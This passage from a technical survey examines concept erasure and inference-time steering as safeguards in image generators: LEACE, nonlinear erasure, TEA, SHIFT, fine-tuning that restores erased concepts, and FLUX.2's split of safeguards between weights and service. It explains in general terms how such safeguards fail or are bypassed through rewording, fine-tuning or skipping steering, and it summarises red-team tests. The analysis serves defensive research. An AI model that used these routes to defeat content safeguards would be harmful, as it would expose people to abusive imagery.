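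Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each group. A test on chest X-rays used diagnosis as the permitted task and the presence of a chest tube as the information to hide. TC-LEACE restored most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE and leaked about as much information about the tube. It isn't obvious how to apply TC-LEACE to a generator, since users' prompts don't fall into two groups.

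### Many patches, layers and steps

LEACE edits one vector per example, but a layer in an image generator produces one for every patch or token. Pooling the patches and fitting a single edit to all of them can miss a concept entirely. Suppose an activation is 1 in the left patch and −1 in the right patch when a concept is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The pooled average is zero in both cases, so LEACE removes nothing, even though the left patch alone reveals whether the concept is present.

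Joining all the patches into one long vector avoids this problem but makes the edit hard to estimate. The bottleneck of the face model that Haas and colleagues studied has 32,768 numbers, so its covariance matrix has more than a billion entries, too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand pictures. The guarantee also applies only to the sample used to fit the edit, as He and colleagues note. The edit is built to make a well-trained linear classifier give a constant score on that sample, so the classifier's failure there doesn't show that the edit will work on new pictures.

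Editing one layer changes the activations that reach later layers, so edits fitted separately on the original model may fail when applied together. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the edits in order, in a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit LEACE again, and so on through the last layer.

The same problem arises between denoising steps, because an edit at one step changes the latent that enters the next. With 20 edited layers and 50 steps, a full version of concept scrubbing would need 1,000 edits fitted in order. Small errors could also accumulate. An error that pushes the picture 0.02 units towards the concept at every step adds up to 1 unit after 50 steps. Classifier-free guidance can magnify errors further. At a guidance scale of 10, a leftover difference of 0.1 between the estimates with and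 without the prompt becomes 1.

Running LEACE this many times could cause another problem, because LEACE can make a vector longer, which ordinary projection never does. In some language models, scrubbing made the activations at certain layers grow until the output was no longer a number. Belrose and colleagues solved this by averaging LEACE with ordinary projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. This still linearly erases the concept, because any weighted average of two edits that equalise the class averages also equalises them.

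### New prompts

The averages also depend on which prompts the researchers use. In the example with two versions of a concept, the averages coincide only because both versions are equally common. If a user's prompts produce only the version at (3, 1), the edited pictures are all at (0, 1), and a linear classifier can separate them perfectly from neutral pictures at (0, 0).

There is evidence of a similar gap in image generation, but it comes from CRCE, a method that retrains the model instead of applying a linear edit. Xue and colleagues found that objects erased with CRCE still appeared in 12.8% of images made from synonyms and descriptions available during training, and in 26.3% of images made from new ones. For fictional characters, the two rates were almost the same.

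### Equal averages don't mean that the concept is absent

Linear erasure is meant to make two classes indistinguishable, and it can do this by adding the concept to pictures that lack it. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this when they applied R-LACE directly to the pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. After they removed one direction for glasses, linear classifiers could hardly do better than guessing who had worn glasses in the original photographs, but the edit had put something like sunglasses on every face. When they applied the method to smiles, it blurred the area around the mouth.

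The LEACE formula is a similar compromise, because it moves the averages of both classes to the overall average. In the example with two versions, the overall average of x₁ is 1.5, so LEACE lowers x₁ from 3 to 1.5 in the concept pictures and raises it from 0 to 1.5 in the neutral ones. If x₁ controls how strongly the concept appears, this weakens the concept in half the pictures and adds it to the other half.

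A different constant term can fix this. The theorem only requires the edit to remove the difference between the averages, so an engineer can shift all the results to the neutral average. In the example, every picture then has x₁ = 0. This raises the mean squared change from 2.25 to 4.5 but leaves neutral pictures unchanged, which is probably more useful for a safeguard than minimizing the mean squared change.

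Linear guardedness isn't necessary for suppressing a concept either. A linear classifier can detect the concept as easily after a reflection as before, by reversing its sign. Yet reflection removed more nudity than projection did in the SDXL test by Gaintseva and colleagues. Their projection met the theorem's condition at best approximately, because the directions came from a distilled version of the model and from different prompts. The comparison still shows that an edit can suppress a concept in the picture while leaving it readable in the activations, since suppression depends on how later layers respond to the edited vector.

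### Erasure against nonlinear readers

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends the R-LACE game to nonlinear features in order to block nonlinear classifiers. It uses kernels, which are functions that compare two vectors as though each had first been expanded into a longer list of features. For a vector of two numbers, one such kernel corresponds to six features, including the squares and the product. In the example with two versions, x₂² is 0 for neutral pictures and 1 for pictures of the concept, so a linear rule on the expanded list can detect the concept.

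After linear erasure, kernel classifiers could still identify gender in text representations with over 99% accuracy. Erasure with a kernel blocked classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

The method would also pose a practical problem in a generator, because it erases the concept from the expanded features, but the rest of the network needs activations in their original form. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a separate neural network to convert the edited features back to that form, which makes the edit approximate.

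Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like a cryptographic code, making it computationally infeasible to find. The conjecture is about arbitrary data, and concepts in trained image generators may be much easier to find.

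Another approach is to match the whole distribution of each class instead of just its average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose a method called LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection P that minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²(class 1, class 2)

where P = UUᵀ. The first term keeps P close to a true projection, and γ sets its weight. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the two classes are after projection. With the kernel they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. A finite sample rarely reaches exactly zero, and the averages may then still differ slightly, so an optional first stage uses a version of LEACE to equalise them.

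The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Removing more hides the concept better but also loses more of the other information. In the example with two versions, matching the distributions requires removing both x₁ and x₂, while linear guardedness requires removing only x₁. The number of directions to remove therefore depends partly on whether the edit must block only linear readers or nonlinear ones too. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on text representations, LEOPARD removed nonlinear information about demographic attributes better than earlier methods, but they did not test it in an image generator.

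### A bound on what the generator draws

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the generated images themselves. Its method retrains the text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the unwanted concept. A discriminator network is trained to predict from each token's vector whether its prompt included the concept, while the encoder is trained to make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable. Another term in the training objective keeps the vectors for prompts without the concept close to their original values.

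Let R_c be the probability that the model draws the concept from a prompt that asks for it, and R_s the same probability for the safe prompts. Their theorem states that

R_c ≤ R_s + ½d

where ½d is the largest difference between the share of unsafe prompts and the share of safe prompts that any classifier in a chosen set can flag. Suppose the best classifier flags 60% of the unsafe prompts and 50% of the safe ones. If safe prompts produce the concept 1% of the time, unsafe prompts can produce it at most 11% of the time.

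This bound holds even with nonlinear layers, skip connections and repeated denoising, because it treats the whole generator as a single function of the text embedding. But the set of classifiers must include rules based on the generator's response, such as "this embedding produces the concept more than 30% of the time". A discriminator that processes one token's vector at a time can't represent every such rule. The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompts used to calculate the probabilities.

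A new discriminator may still detect a concept after training has defeated the original one. In the R-LACE study, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a language model to fool a gender classifier. That classifier's accuracy ended up close to chance, but new classifiers trained afterwards identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

Farashah and colleagues report that TEA resisted attempts to recover erased concepts better than the other methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and that it had the lowest recovery rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Training takes seconds, and generation takes no extra time. These results are direct evidence that TEA works against the attacks tested, but they don't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

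### How to test LEACE in an image generator

None of the image-generation studies described so far applied LEACE and checked whether the concept disappeared from the pictures. In the closest test, which used text generators, Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models then predicted text. For the smallest LLaMA model, the score worsened from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte (lower is better), while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The models evidently relied on the information that LEACE removed. But the test did not measure whether the models could still use grammar, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

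A test on images could start with a concept that classifiers detect reliably, such as glasses. Researchers would write prompts that name glasses, that only imply them, and that ask for related things the model should still be able to generate, such as hats. They would generate images with the original model, record its activations, and label each image by whether it shows glasses. They would then fit LEACE to a single layer, and later to all the layers and denoising steps in order, holding out some prompts of each kind for the final test.

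The comparison should include ordinary projection along the difference of averages, removal of a random direction, and a version of LEACE that moves everything to the neutral average. For each edit, the researchers would train new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the edited activations for the unused prompts, and count how many pictures show glasses. They would also check whether the edit added glasses to pictures that originally had none, which a removal rate would miss.

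If linear classifiers fail on the new prompts but glasses appear as often as before, linear guardedness is a poor measure of removal for that concept. The researchers could then extend the edit to the skip connections and the text embedding, separately and together, to find out which carries the information about glasses that the original edit missed. If glasses become rare only when the edit moves everything to the neutral average, the problem is LEACE's constant term, and the direction itself may be good enough.

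## When does steering during sampling work as a safeguard?

Steering during sampling protects people only if the program that generates the images applies it. That program contains the vectors, thresholds and strengths, while the model's weights stay unchanged. *SHIFT* says its method "does not remove the concept from the model weights". The method is meant for hosted models, which run on a company's own servers and give users only the finished images.

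The table compares steering with a removal method that changes the weights, in three settings.

| Setting | Who runs the sampling program | Steering step | Removal in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The host | Runs on every image | Stays in place |
| Hosted model that users may fine-tune | The host | Runs on every image, but the vectors may fit less well | Later training can undo it |
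| Downloadable weights | The user | The user can leave it out | Comes with the model, but later training can undo it |

### Hosted models

Users of a hosted model can change the prompt, and sometimes the starting noise, but they can't skip the steering step. They may still find prompts on which it fails. Simple rewording was not enough in one small test in *SHIFT*, which used three descriptions of Snoopy that don't name him, such as "the Peanuts dog". Steering lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 22–25 to 14–17 on these prompts, and from 28 to 14 when the prompt named him. *SHIFT* did not test users who keep adjusting a prompt until the steering fails.

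Even a safeguard that rarely fails is likely to fail at least once over enough attempts. If it fails on 1% of images, independently each time, someone who generates 100 images has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A host can limit requests, check the finished images and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when people run the model on their own computers.

Steering also lets a host respond quickly when a new concept needs to be removed. SHIFT takes 8.3 minutes to build the vectors and classifiers for a concept from 20 prompt pairs, and 15.8 minutes from 135. EraseAnything, which trains a LoRA for each concept, takes a reported 48 minutes. Fitting the classifiers takes more than half of the 8.3 minutes, while running the prompts through the network takes only 22 seconds. The files for one concept occupy 243 MB. If steering against a new concept causes problems, the host can delete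 its files without affecting the other concepts or the underlying model.

The steering strength can vary with the prompt. SHIFT's prompt-similarity factor turns off steering of the transformer blocks for 44% to 77% of everyday captions, depending on the concept. Applying a constant strength to every prompt removed slightly more nudity but worsened FID by 0.67, compared with 0.28 when the strength varied.

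Steering strength could also vary between users. Yoon and colleagues note that people with post-traumatic stress disorder may find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. A host could steer one person's images away from these subjects without changing anyone else's. With weight edits, the host would need a separate version of the model for that person.

The drawback of steering during sampling is that it adds time to every image. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, SAFREE and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion each took about three seconds longer per image than models edited with UCE or ESD. Each model needs to be edited only once, which takes about 1 second with UCE and 4,500 seconds with ESD. SAFREE's extra time therefore exceeds UCE's editing time after one image and ESD's after about 1,500. Over a million images, it adds up to about 850 hours of computing.

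SAFREE costs more to run, so a busy service would choose it for its flexibility. Steering compares better on cost when the method adds less work at each step, or when the model is very large and expensive to retrain.

### When users can fine-tune a hosted model

A host may let users train the model further on their own images, for example to teach it a product or a drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects concepts that developers have removed from the weights. They applied seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen images of the same general kind as the removed concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities.

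The table gives results for four of the methods, before and after fine-tuning. The first two columns show how often a classifier recognised the erased celebrities or objects. The last column shows how often the Q16 detector flagged images generated from prompts likely to produce hate, harassment, violence or self-harm.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
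| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The new training images did not show the erased celebrities and were not chosen to bring the concept back, so users could undo a removal by accident. How much of the concept returns depends heavily on the method. UCE's closed-form edit hardly changed, although it had removed little of the unsafe content to begin with. The erased character Iron Man did not return with UCE, but he reappeared in 10% of images with ESD and 37% with EraseDiff.

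Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain why concepts return. They proved that fine-tuning brings back some of the concept whenever its changes overlap even slightly with the subspace that the removal method suppressed. Some overlap is likely in a real network, which has many related concepts.

A removed concept can return when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In one example, a model edited to remove cars generated a car after fine-tuning, although the prompt asked for an aeroplane. This could be a problem for methods such as SHIFT, which set the steering strength by comparing the prompt with the concept, because they may steer only weakly away from cars when the prompt is about an aeroplane. CASteer measures the concept in the network's activations, so it might work better in this case.

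The steering step still runs after fine-tuning, because the host runs the sampling program. But fine-tuning may change the directions that represent a concept, and the stored vectors would then match them less closely. Some evidence suggests that directions can persist through further training. The nudity vectors that *SHIFT* computed separately for FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for vectors of different concepts, and schnell's vectors worked almost as well on dev as dev's own. These are two versions of one developer's model, though, and a user who trains on many pictures of the unwanted concept might change its direction more. The host could compute new vectors for each fine-tuned model, which takes 8 to 16 minutes per concept.

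Steering and weight edits can interfere with each other when combined as an extra precaution, although *SHIFT* describes them as complementary. Shin and colleagues found that SAFREE made two of four edited models less safe. SHIFT could have a similar problem if someone computed its vectors on an edited model, because it compares prompts with and without the concept's name. If the model no longer responds to the name, the two prompts may produce almost the same activations and give a poor direction. A host would have to test the combination.

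### Building a projection into downloadable weights

People who download a model's weights choose their own sampling program. A developer can supply steering vectors along with the weights, but the vectors have no effect unless the program loads and applies them.

CASteer is a partial exception because an engineer can merge an unclipped projection into a layer's final matrix W by replacing W with (I − ssᵀ)W, where s is the concept's direction, as described earlier. If s is (1, 0), for example, this sets the top row of W to zero. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that the cross-attention blocks of SDXL and SANA end with such a matrix. Any program that loads the modified weights then applies the projection automatically, with no extra computation.

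The merger requires a single direction per layer that works at every denoising step. Gaintseva and colleagues get this direction from a distilled version of the model that needs only one step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no such version, so they use a different direction at each step, and no single matrix can reproduce steering that changes between steps.

A fixed matrix also can't adapt to its input, which rules out clipping and any gate that depends on the prompt. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with reflection, leaving out clipping moderately raised the share of inappropriate images on the I2P prompts, from 25.6% to 28.9% overall and from 29.0% to 35.5% for hate. Building the edit into the weights also fixes its strength and makes it harder to reverse, because correcting a mistake means releasing new weights.

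The model may still contain information about the concept after an engineer changes W. If a layer's output has 1,280 numbers, the projection removes one dimension and leaves 1,279. The weights outside these matrices, which also help to form the picture, don't change. In the SDXL test described earlier, projection left about 30% of the nudity detections. Reflection left fewer even though it discards no information, and an engineer can merge it in the same way.

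Xie and colleagues distinguish this kind of suppression from machine unlearning, which aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted data. A low count on a standard test is weak evidence of unlearning. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that an edited model can pass a test that uses one fixed seed and still produce the concept from other starting noise. I2P supplies one seed with each prompt, so a perfect score covers only 4,703 combinations of prompt and starting noise.

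A built-in projection is still useful for people who run the model as released. It can reduce unrequested nudity without requiring them to set up a safeguard. It protects much less against someone willing to change the weights.

### Where FLUX.2's safeguards are

Black Forest Labs divides the safeguards for FLUX.2, its family of diffusion transformers, between the weights and the service, according to its documents. The family includes hosted models and several with downloadable weights. The largest downloadable model, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion parameters. At its announcement, people could run it locally or use it through outside hosts such as Replicate and Cloudflare (Black Forest Labs, 2025). The developer therefore does not always control the sampling program.

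*FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs' model card for one of the smaller FLUX.2 models, lists several safeguards, but not steering the network's activations. According to the card, two safeguards are in the weights, because the company filtered pornographic material and known images of child sexual abuse out of the training data and then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress certain concepts. On its own service, the company may also filter prompts, uploaded images and finished images, and it adds signed metadata to show that an image came from its model.

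The downloadable versions also come with filters, but these work only if the people running the model use them. For the versions with 9 billion parameters, the licence, *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md*, requires users either to maintain content filters or to have the output reviewed for unlawful and infringing content before they distribute it. FLUX.2 dev has a similar rule. Its model card, which the company Unsloth reproduces in *FLUX.2 dev*, adds that Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to check that they comply.

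The versions with 4 billion parameters have a more permissive licence, and Black Forest Labs only encourages filters. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA, also tells them to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. These versions run on consumer graphics cards with about 13 GB of memory, so a private user may have no safeguards except those in the weights.

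A developer has little control over copies of a model once it releases the weights. Users must log in and accept the licence to download FLUX.2 dev from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page, but Unsloth offers the same weights under the same licence without that step. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw a model if someone finds a weakness after its release. On a hosted service, one update would fix the weakness for every user.

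The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test how easily people could get the models to produce sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded photographs, and people judged the results. Safety fine-tuning reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. This is good evidence that safeguards in the weights can help when people run a model as released.

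The tests did not directly measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning or added LoRAs, although Black Forest Labs recommends the klein base model for both. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models. The results from *Unstable Unlearning* are a reason to test the safeguards after such changes, but they come from older models whose developers had removed the concepts only after training. Filtering the training data may make FLUX.2 more resistant, because a model trained on few examples of a concept has less to recover.
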